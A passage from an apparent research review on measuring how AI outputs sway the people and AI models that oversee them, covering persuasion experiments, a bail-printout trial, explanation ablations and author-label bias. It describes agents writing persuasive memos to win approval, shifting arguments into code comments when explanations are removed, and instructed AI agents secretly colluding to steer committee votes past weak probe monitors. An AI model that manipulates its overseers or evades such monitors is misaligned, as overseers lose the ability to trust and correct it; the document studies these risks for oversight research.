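The choice of advocate clearly changed decisions, and Suttle and Lillis tried to find out why. They gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. In all eight match-ups between versions of the same model with and without the summary, the version with it won more often. The margins were small, but eight out of eight is unlikely to be luck, so legal content made some difference. They also asked two law graduates to compare arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed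 with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, which makes their ratings an unreliable standard.

Statisticians face the same difficulty whenever they vary a text. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) give the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Measuring the effect of swapping one exact paragraph for another would be of little use to the instructor, who needs to know which features raise enrolment. Wibisono and Wang's method searches many texts for the feature with the largest effect, and it can hold the content fixed while looking for differences in style. Here, an experimenter could similarly collect many memos on many cases, or have model B's memo rewritten in model A's style with the facts unchanged. Even then, simple estimates can be badly biased because a text carries other information along with the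 feature of interest, as Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. Removing one component at a time from the original memo is often cleaner.

### No comparison model is neutral

The 24-point gap also doesn't show which memo moved the overseer. If the overseer would have approved 66% of the time with no memo, model A's memo had almost no effect and model B's lowered approval by 22 points. If it would have approved 20% of the time, both memos raised approval, and the swap doesn't reveal the 24-point rise caused by model B's memo.

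Adding reruns with no memo helps to tell these apart. But an overseer without a memo has less information and may treat its absence as a warning sign, so this baseline isn't perfectly neutral either. Investigators can also replace the memo with a short statement of the facts in a fixed format. Reporting several such baselines is more informative than picking a single rival model, especially if the investigator could have picked the rival after seeing the results.

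Suttle and Lillis show that swapping advocates can fail to reveal how easily a judge is swayed. One of their judges, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, appeared to be the hardest to sway, because the stronger advocate's advantage was smaller with it than with any other judge. But when it read one argument for the side opposite to its decision without arguments, it reversed itself in 82% of trials. Its decisions without arguments were somewhat unstable, with the more common verdict in each case coming up 72% of the time, but not unstable enough to explain so many reversals. Reversing the order of the two sides also changed 58% of its decisions. This judge was very easy to sway, but it was poor at telling a strong argument from a weak one, so swapping one advocate for another made little difference.

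Two models may also influence an overseer in the same way because they learned from similar data. If both describe an untested change as "fully backward compatible" and the overseer believes it each time, the approval rates will match and the measured influence will be zero. Models from different developers can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on 84 items that a specialised scoring model had confidently got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96–97% of their verdicts. Those were errors of judgement, not attempts at persuasion, so the figure doesn't measure how often two models would write equally misleading memos. It suggests, though, that choosing a comparison model from another company is a weak safeguard.

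### When the model is no longer there

The overseer has to be available for every run, but the models that wrote the two memos don't, because an investigator can store the memos indefinitely. Suttle and Lillis lost access to Gemini 3 Pro before a follow-up experiment and had to use version 3.1, so they reran the original prompts on it to keep the comparison fair. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison between two Gemini versions because the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. Canale and Soulis note that hosted models can also change over time, and that only the open-weight workers in their study can be held to a fixed version.

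If the investigator runs all of model A's memos before model B's, an unannounced update to the overseer partway through could by itself create a gap between the two approval rates. Running the memos in random order prevents this, because any change in the overseer then affects both rates about equally. If the overseer has been retired, rerunning the case on its successor measures how the successor responds to the memo. The successor may be easier or harder to sway, so without a working copy of the old model, it remains unclear whether the memo influenced the original approval.

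## How is influence on people measured when a person cannot be rerun?

Researchers usually measure an AI's influence on people by randomly choosing which cases or which people get the AI's input, then comparing the average decisions in the two groups. They can also show the same case to the same person twice, but the person may remember the case, have learned something since, or judge differently on another day.

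### Asking the same person twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much experts' ratings of the same idea change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round included six new ideas from an AI system and one idea from a recent paper in the participant's own field. The idea from the paper was the same in both rounds, which participants did not know in advance.

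On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Individual scores moved much more. The typical random error in a single rating was about 1.6 points, and the difference between two ratings contains two such errors. One person's score therefore has to move by about

1.96 × √2 × 1.6 ≈ 4.4 points,

nearly half the scale, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose a reviewer gives an AI agent's proposal a 4 and then, three weeks later, reads the agent's defence of it and gives it a 7. The same reviewer might have moved that far without reading anything.

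The length of the gap, the order of the ideas and the quality of the ideas just before the repeated one did not explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown used to the rating form, or that reading AI-generated ideas may have changed their standards. If the ideas did change their standards, the second rating is not a clean placebo run, because the AI had already influenced the person.

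The study also shows how drift in ratings can look like improvement in the ideas. After the first round, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the participants' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score. That change was uncertain, so the tuning may still have helped a little.

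An experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), is probably the closest anyone has come to rerunning a professional. In one of its three designs, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' chest X-rays four times, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Each time, the researchers changed whether the radiologist saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. They also checked whether radiologists remembered the predictions from earlier sessions. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the break seems to have been long enough. The same break might not be long enough for an official who remembers a striking case.

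Across all three designs, showing radiologists the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. It did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Accuracy was judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

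Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(old odds).

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was smaller than d). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

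A person can discount an AI's advice and still move too far towards it. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30%, partly because of a shadow that the AI also detected. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent of what the radiologist had seen, but because of the overlap it should multiply them by only 1.5, which gives 39%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √4 = 2 and arrives at 46%.

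### The Dane County bail trial

Most officials decide each case only once, so researchers randomise across cases instead. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a points formula, uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

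In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes gave more information. The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 people's first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

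The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% of cases with it, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The rise of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their counts also show where the judge's decisions changed:

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
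|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge was more lenient when the recommendation was lenient and harsher when it was harsh. These changes almost entirely cancelled out, and the judge issued 705 signature bonds in each group. Anyone who compared only the number of releases would have concluded that the printout had no influence.

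As with the AI agent's justifications in the earlier invented example, these averages don't show which decisions the printout changed, so we can't tell from them whether a particular person had to post bail because of it. In 716 cases, the judge had the printout and agreed with the recommendation. The printout could have caused anywhere from about 7% to 40% of those agreements.

### Did the printout improve the judge's decisions?

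Greater agreement with a recommendation is good only if the recommendation is good. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the printout, and following the recommendation automatically. A decision counts as an error if the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then misses court or commits a crime (a false negative), or requires cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond (a false positive).

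False positives are hard to count. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Overseers of AI agents create the same problem when they block an upload, because they never find out whether it would have done harm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues address this problem by using randomisation and assuming that the trial was single-blind, meaning that the arrested person did not know whether the judge had the printout. The printout could then affect the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told people that a formula had rated them dangerous and this changed how they behaved.

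Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases and sees the printout in a randomly chosen 1,000 of them. Without the printout, the judge releases 700 people on signature bonds, of whom 560 behave well and 140 do not. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 behave well and 130 do not. Let N be the number of people in each group who would behave well on a signature bond. N is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. The false positives, people who would have behaved well but were not released on a signature bond, number N − 560 without the printout and N − 590 with it. Subtracting cancels N and shows that the printout prevented 30 false positives. It also prevented 10 false negatives, people who were released and did not behave well, so there were 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The experiment identifies this difference, apart from sampling error, but not the total number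 of errors in either group.

The printout influenced the judge, but in the real data it made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

The comparison between the judge and the recommendation alone is less exact, because the trial had no group in which the recommendation took effect automatically. Cases where the judge and the formula agree don't affect the comparison, since both are right or both are wrong. If the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. But if the judge required cash when the formula recommended a signature bond, there is no record of how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. This happened in 9.4% of cases without the printout and 7.4% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results these people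 could have produced to get lower and upper bounds on the difference.

The bounds were narrow enough to show that following the recommendation automatically would have produced more false positives than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an open-weight language model that the researchers asked to decide from the same facts. But for missed court dates, the data favour the judge alone over the formula only if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive.

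The method also judges every decision by what would happen on a signature bond. Requiring cash bail from someone who would commit a crime with or without it therefore counts as correct, even though the bail would not prevent the crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring decisions by what would happen under each option, which requires stronger assumptions. It applies this approach to a newer trial of the same assessment, covering 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. Judges there were much harsher than the recommendations. They required cash bail when the assessment recommended release in 52.7% of all cases if they had not been shown the assessment, and in 46.1% if they had. The assessment therefore influenced judges here too, although the raw comparison does not show whether their decisions improved.

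### When one judge handles both groups

Only one judge took part in the Dane County trial, and that judge saw the printout in about half of the cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this could distort the result. The usual analysis assumes that a printout in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. But a judge who gets the printout only half the time may ignore it to stay consistent across cases, and the trial would then understate the effect of always providing it. Or the judge may learn from the printouts which facts predict trouble and apply this to cases without one. The printouts would then influence decisions in both groups of cases, which would shrink the difference between them.

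In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the recommendations only if more than a certain share of past cases came with one. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides recommendations in half the cases will find no effect, even though providing them in every case would have a large one. In their other models, judges stop responding after too many high-risk warnings or too many wrong predictions. They simulated this behaviour using the Dane County data, so their work shows what could go wrong, not what the real judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues point to earlier evidence from the trial that is consistent with no carry-over between cases.

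Judges can carry habits from one defendant's case to the next. The remedy is to randomise at two levels, first assigning each judge to see the recommendation in a quarter, half or all of their cases, and then randomly selecting those cases. This requires many judges. Utah permanently assigned each defendant to one group, which keeps a person's later arrests in the same group but does not stop judges' habits from carrying over between defendants. An AI overseer that starts each case with no memory of the last one doesn't have this problem.

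### How strongly can AI sway people in conversation?

Researchers can also randomise across people, and these experiments can be much larger when the participants are members of the public rather than judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to chat with an AI about something non-political as a kind of placebo. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

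The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead over them to 4.1 points.

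The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limit, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The researchers did not randomise the number of claims by itself, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of the limit. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner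 had made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Some of their findings probably apply to auditors too. An AI agent can make claims faster than a reviewer can check them, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the topic (5.4 points versus 7.0).

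Other features of the experiment make it a poor model of oversight. The participants were paid volunteers who had no duty to find faults and nothing to lose by agreeing. They were also giving opinions on policy, whereas a reviewer can often test whether software works. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. A fourth experiment did involve real money, and the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 14.7 pence more per £1 bonus than professional canvassers did, but a reviewer who approves a dangerous command risks much more than £1.

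When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This follow-up was not preregistered. The drop would be reassuring about a reviewer's long-term views, but less so about a single approval, because reviewers often decide within minutes of reading the AI's argument.

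### Reviewers who checked the AI's answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used a task much closer to oversight. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right (the true figure was 75%). They reported their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research.

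Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. The group without extra help chose the correct answer 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave. The other group, which also received questions GPT-4 had written to guide their research, scored 73%. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions written for the AI's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

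An earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similarly discouraging result. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. When people saw the model's arguments for both answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This fits the comments of some participants, who took finding nothing that contradicted the AI as a reason to trust it. But the main experiment randomised only the research questions, and everyone saw the AI's answer before doing any research. A question that misled GPT-4 might also mislead a layperson with a search engine, so participants could have grown more confident in the same wrong answer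 even without seeing the AI's answer. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to see the AI's answer either before the research or only after recording a final judgement.

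## Which part of the AI's input does the influencing?

An ablation removes one part of what the overseer sees, or disables one part of a model, and leaves everything else in place. If the overseer's decisions change, they depended on that part. In a field experiment with 228 evaluators, an AI's bare recommendation had most of the influence. Its written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, and in those cases the difference was large.

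An experimenter can remove the AI's recommendation, its explanation, its statement of confidence or any tailoring to the reader. They can also hide the author's name, or remove the memory or reward of agents that collude. Disabling something inside a model is harder because it requires access to the model's internal computations, which outsiders don't have if they can reach the model only through a developer's interface.

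### Recommendations with and without reasons

MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, gets more applications than its staff can easily screen. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 non-experts, mostly business students, screen 48 applications to its 2024 health challenge. They made 3,002 decisions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Every evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random:

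- no recommendation from an AI;
- GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application on each of five criteria;
- the same recommendations, with GPT-4's written reasons.

The last two conditions differ only in the reasons, so comparing them isolates what the reasons added. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two were matters of judgement, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The share of applications that evaluators passed depended on what GPT-4 had recommended:

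| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The recommendation alone changed decisions in all three rows. Adding reasons made no detectable difference in the first two, but in the third it lowered the pass rate by another 11.5 points (p = 0.006). Evaluators may have relied on the reasons in that case because they had no fact to check. But the recommendation alone had already brought the pass rate for factual failures down to 18%, which left less room for a further drop. Experts were no harder to sway than non-experts when GPT-4 recommended a rejection.

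In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), evaluators agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of decisions when they could not see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The paper reports that evaluators with AI help were "19% more likely" to agree with the AI. This evidently refers to the 19-percentage-point rise from 54% to 73%, which is a relative increase of 35%.

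GPT-4 rejected some applications that expert judges rated highly. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports that evaluators overrode these mistaken rejections 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time when they also saw the reasons. Showing the reasons therefore tripled the share of these applications that evaluators wrongly rejected, from 20% to 60%. Overrides fell much less across all of GPT-4's rejections, from 40% to 35%, so showing the reasons seems to have done the most harm where GPT-4 was wrong. Ayoubi doesn't say how many applications the 80% and 40% cover, but GPT-4 rejected only 28 in total, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

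Accounts of the experiment differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. According to the 2025 abstract, recommendations improved screening with or without reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In both accounts, recommendations with reasons were no better than recommendations without them.

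The screening website offered an AI-generated summary of each application, apparently in all three conditions, including the one labeled "no AI". The experiment therefore can't show whether the summaries influenced anyone. It also had no condition that gave the AI's reasons without its recommendation. Such a condition would be hard to create, because a paragraph explaining why an application falls short reveals the recommendation.

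### The effect of having any explanation at all

Deleting an explanation removes both its arguments and a block of text that may reassure readers regardless of its content. Experimenters can separate these two effects with a placebo explanation, which has text but no useful content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included a placebo when testing AI-written explanations for predictions. The real explanations raised self-reported confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks, and the placebo showed that the increase came from the presence of text, not its content. Explanations also made an AI judge worse at flagging unreliable predictions.

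An AI may mislead its overseers without trying to persuade them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers, with and without explanations. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation lowered the judges' average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. The rate fell by about 20 points for the open-source judges, but two proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when these came with an explanation.

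An overseer without an explanation, like one without a memo, may have less information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. An AI overseer checks restaurant recommendations, some of which break one of the user's requirements, and it always sees the customer review that reveals the error. The experimenters vary only the visible record of the assistant's work and the labels on the evidence, so missing information can't explain why an overseer misses an error.

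Experimenters can also test a part of the input by adding it instead of removing it. In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), people accepted an AI's answers more often when they saw its reasoning or a later explanation, whether or not the answers were correct. Of the formats tested, only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Model size, training, prompting and personalisation

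An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), varied how the persuading AI was built and instructed. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers compared four possible sources of persuasive power:

- Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive.
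- The choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence.
- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion.
- Personalising the arguments to the participant added less than one point.

The first two figures are relative increases, so a 51% increase would raise an 8-point shift in opinion to about 12 points. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If these results hold for overseers, removing personal details from an agent's messages would protect them much less than limiting or checking its factual claims.

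### When the effects of the parts don't add up

Suppose an AI agent's memo can include an explanation of a software change, a statement that the agent is 95% sure the change is safe, or both. An AI overseer approves the change at these rates:

| | No statement of confidence | Statement of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 40% | 45% |
| **Explanation** | 45% | 70% |

Deleting the explanation from the full memo lowers approval by 25 points, and so does deleting the statement of confidence. Those two effects sum to 50 points, but the two components together raised approval by only 30. Adding either one to a bare memo raises approval by just 5 points. The components interact, and the size of the interaction is

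70 − 45 − 45 + 40 = 20 points.

The explanation's effect can correctly be given as either 5 or 25 points, because it depends on what else is in the memo. An investigator who wants to know whether the explanation influenced the approval of this memo needs the 25, since the memo also contained the statement of confidence. Averaging the two figures gives each component 15 points, which adds up to 30. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a convention for dividing up the credit, and no single deletion would change approval by 15 points.

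Components can also be redundant. If either of two components alone raised approval to 70%, and both together also raised it to 70%, deleting one at a time would change nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. This could easily happen if a memo reports the same test result twice. Testing every combination solves the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component and reaches 1,024 for ten.

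Ablation can also lead the overseer to refuse because the memo looks tampered with, for example if it says "for the reasons above" and the experimenter has deleted the reasons. Substituting neutral text of similar length helps. If the experimenter instead forbids explanations and lets the agent write a new memo, the agent may move its argument into the code comments. Approval might then barely fall, even though the explanation had strongly influenced the overseer in the original memo.

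Researchers often try to find out how a component works by adding a possible intermediate step, called a mediator, to a statistical model. The component's coefficient can shrink even if the mediator has no effect on the outcome, so researchers can be wrong when they conclude from the shrinkage that the component's effect runs through the mediator.

Suppose overseers rate their confidence in a proposal out of 10. Half the proposals are weak and half are strong, but the analyst has no record of which are which. Without an explanation, weak proposals get a confidence of 5 and 40% approval, and strong ones get 6 and 50%. An explanation, added at random, raises confidence by one point and approval by 10 points for both kinds. Among decisions with a confidence of 6, the proposals with an explanation are therefore weak and those without are strong, and both have 50% approval. Adding confidence to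 the regression thus reduces the explanation's coefficient from 10 points to zero. This would happen if the explanation worked entirely by raising confidence, but also if confidence had no effect on approval, and explanations and strong proposals each raised both separately.

Lane and colleagues' analysis of mouse clicks is open to a similar doubt. When evaluators saw GPT-4's reasons, those who clicked around an application more were more likely to override a rejection on factual grounds. Closer scrutiny may have led to the overrides, but nobody assigned evaluators to click more, and some may have done so because they already disagreed and wanted evidence for their view.

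### Erasing a direction inside a model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is colluding. A simple probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations. The further a model's activations lie along that direction, the higher the probe's score for collusion. Researchers can test whether the model uses the direction by erasing it from the activations while the model writes.

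Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tried this on committees of three to eight AI agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between the option the evidence supported and a worse one. Some agents were secretly told to steer the committee towards the worse option, and an attempt counted as successful if all of them voted for it. Attempts normally succeeded 41% of the time. Erasing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations lowered the success rate to 26% (interval 18% to 35%). Erasing a random direction left it at 43%, so the drop was not simply the result of tampering with the model.

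The colluders therefore made some use of that direction. But they still succeeded in about a quarter of attempts with it erased. Adding it to agents that had refused to collude did not make them collude, even when Mohsin and Rahman added it strongly enough to garble the agents' text. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the erasure, in which case the 15-point drop understates what the direction normally contributes.

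The probe's accuracy could not have established any of this. In earlier tests of such probes, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. The instruction could have caused both the collusion and a distinctive pattern of activations. A probe that detected only the instruction would have predicted collusion very well without detecting anything about the agent's choice.

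Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen refuser, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A probe built with a published method scored 0.46. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction and the agents' private messages from the text the model read. So it had mostly been detecting the instruction, or the extra note that told refusers they had declined. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it also flagged 59% of instructed colluders that never acted on the instruction.

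Removing the instruction, like any unnatural input, can produce activations unlike those the probe was trained on. Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. This probe still scored 0.73 after the same removal, so the edit had not destroyed all the useful information, and the activations seem to carry some trace of the decision. The probe would still make a weak monitor, because with false alarms held to 1%, its best version caught only 45% of attempts before the vote.

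These experiments intervened on the agents trying to steer the committee. To find out what makes an AI overseer responsive to an agent's memo, researchers would have to erase directions in the overseer while it reads the memo. They would also need to test influence that arises without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman applied their main probe, without retraining, to collusion that had emerged this way, and it did no better than chance. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because those agents had discussed their collusion openly.

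## What changes when overseers do not know whose work they are judging?

An overseer's verdict can depend on who it thinks produced the work. In an experiment with ten AI judges, the same sets of story ingredients scored about 4.9 out of 7 when the judge was told it had chosen them itself, and about 4.5 when told another model had. Who had really chosen them made almost no difference. Experimenters find such effects by hiding the author or naming a false one. But many AI overseers can work out where a text came from without being told, and a text can still persuade them when they don't know its author.

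### Hidden names, true names and false names

Suppose models A and B each write a memo supporting the same software change. An AI overseer judges each memo many times, with no name on it, with model A's name and with model B's name, and approves the change at these rates:

| Memo written by | No name | "Model A" | "Model B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 45% |

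Hiding the author's identity isolates the effect of the text itself. With no name on either memo, model A's memo gets 10 points more approval than the other. If the overseer doesn't recognise the author, that difference must come from the memo's content and style.

When overseers know who wrote each memo, as they would in ordinary use, the gap is 25 points (70% against 45%). This gap reflects both the content of the memos and the reputations of the models.

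Assigning the name at random, so that it is sometimes false, isolates the effect of reputation. Either memo's approval rate is 15 points higher under model A's name than under model B's. Compared with no name, model A's name raises approval by 10 points and model B's lowers it by 5.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used all three designs in one experiment. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models compared the two versions and picked the better match for each style. They chose GPT-4's version this often:

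| | No author named | True authors | Authors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The AI models had almost no preference between Queneau's writing and the AI's until they saw the names. A test with only the true labels would have suggested that they thought Queneau much the better stylist. Swapping the names moved the models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. Queneau's fame explains little of the models' bias, because they were similarly biased when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

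One of the styles bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version in 29% of trials under its true label and in 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written (18%, down from 39%), though only about 30 people saw each labelling. The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. In a second experiment, models judged the same pairs under true and swapped labels. In 30% of the cases where they argued about rule-following both times, they used the argument to favour a different text. An overseer's explanation of its verdict is therefore poor evidence that the author's name did not affect it.

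The AI models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and literary style has no right answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found the opposite ranking, with labels biasing people more than models when both judged fallacious arguments. Its unlabelled group also helps show which label changed trust. Among participants who remembered their label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments credited to a human, 2.88 for comments credited to an AI and 2.71 for unlabelled comments. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so the human label seems to have raised trust, while the AI label did not detectably lower it.

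### The Greek teachers

Reviewers of an AI's work usually have to decide whether to change a proposed answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied this decision with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For half the teachers, the mark was too harsh because four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8; for the others, it was too lenient because only one was correct and the work deserved a 2. The study also randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the study measured how far it was from the fair one.

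When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 if it was attributed to an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased this error by 22%, based on an adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The raw difference of 0.20 points gives an increase of 14%.

The adjustment first compares teachers within the same county and subject, which gives an estimate of 0.26. Accounting for characteristics such as age, experience and usual leniency raises the estimate to 0.30. Even with random assignment, the colleague group could by chance include more teachers who tend to leave marks alone, which would inflate its error and hide part of the label's effect. The adjustment would then recover that part. The adjustment also gives more weight to counties where the two labels were evenly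 mixed. The interval for the adjusted estimate, 0.10 to 0.50, includes the raw gap, so the evidence for a modest effect is stronger than the evidence for the 22% figure.

For lenient marks, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label. The adjusted difference was −0.11, with an interval of −0.63 to 0.41. This is a null result, but the label may still have had an effect, since the interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. In a pooled analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. However, the two separate estimates are only about 1.4 standard errors apart if treated as independent, so the asymmetry needs replication.

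Every proposed mark was labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label made teachers defer more or the colleague label made them defer less. It also can't show how much the proposed mark of 5 influenced teachers regardless of its source, because nobody graded the work without seeing a proposed mark.

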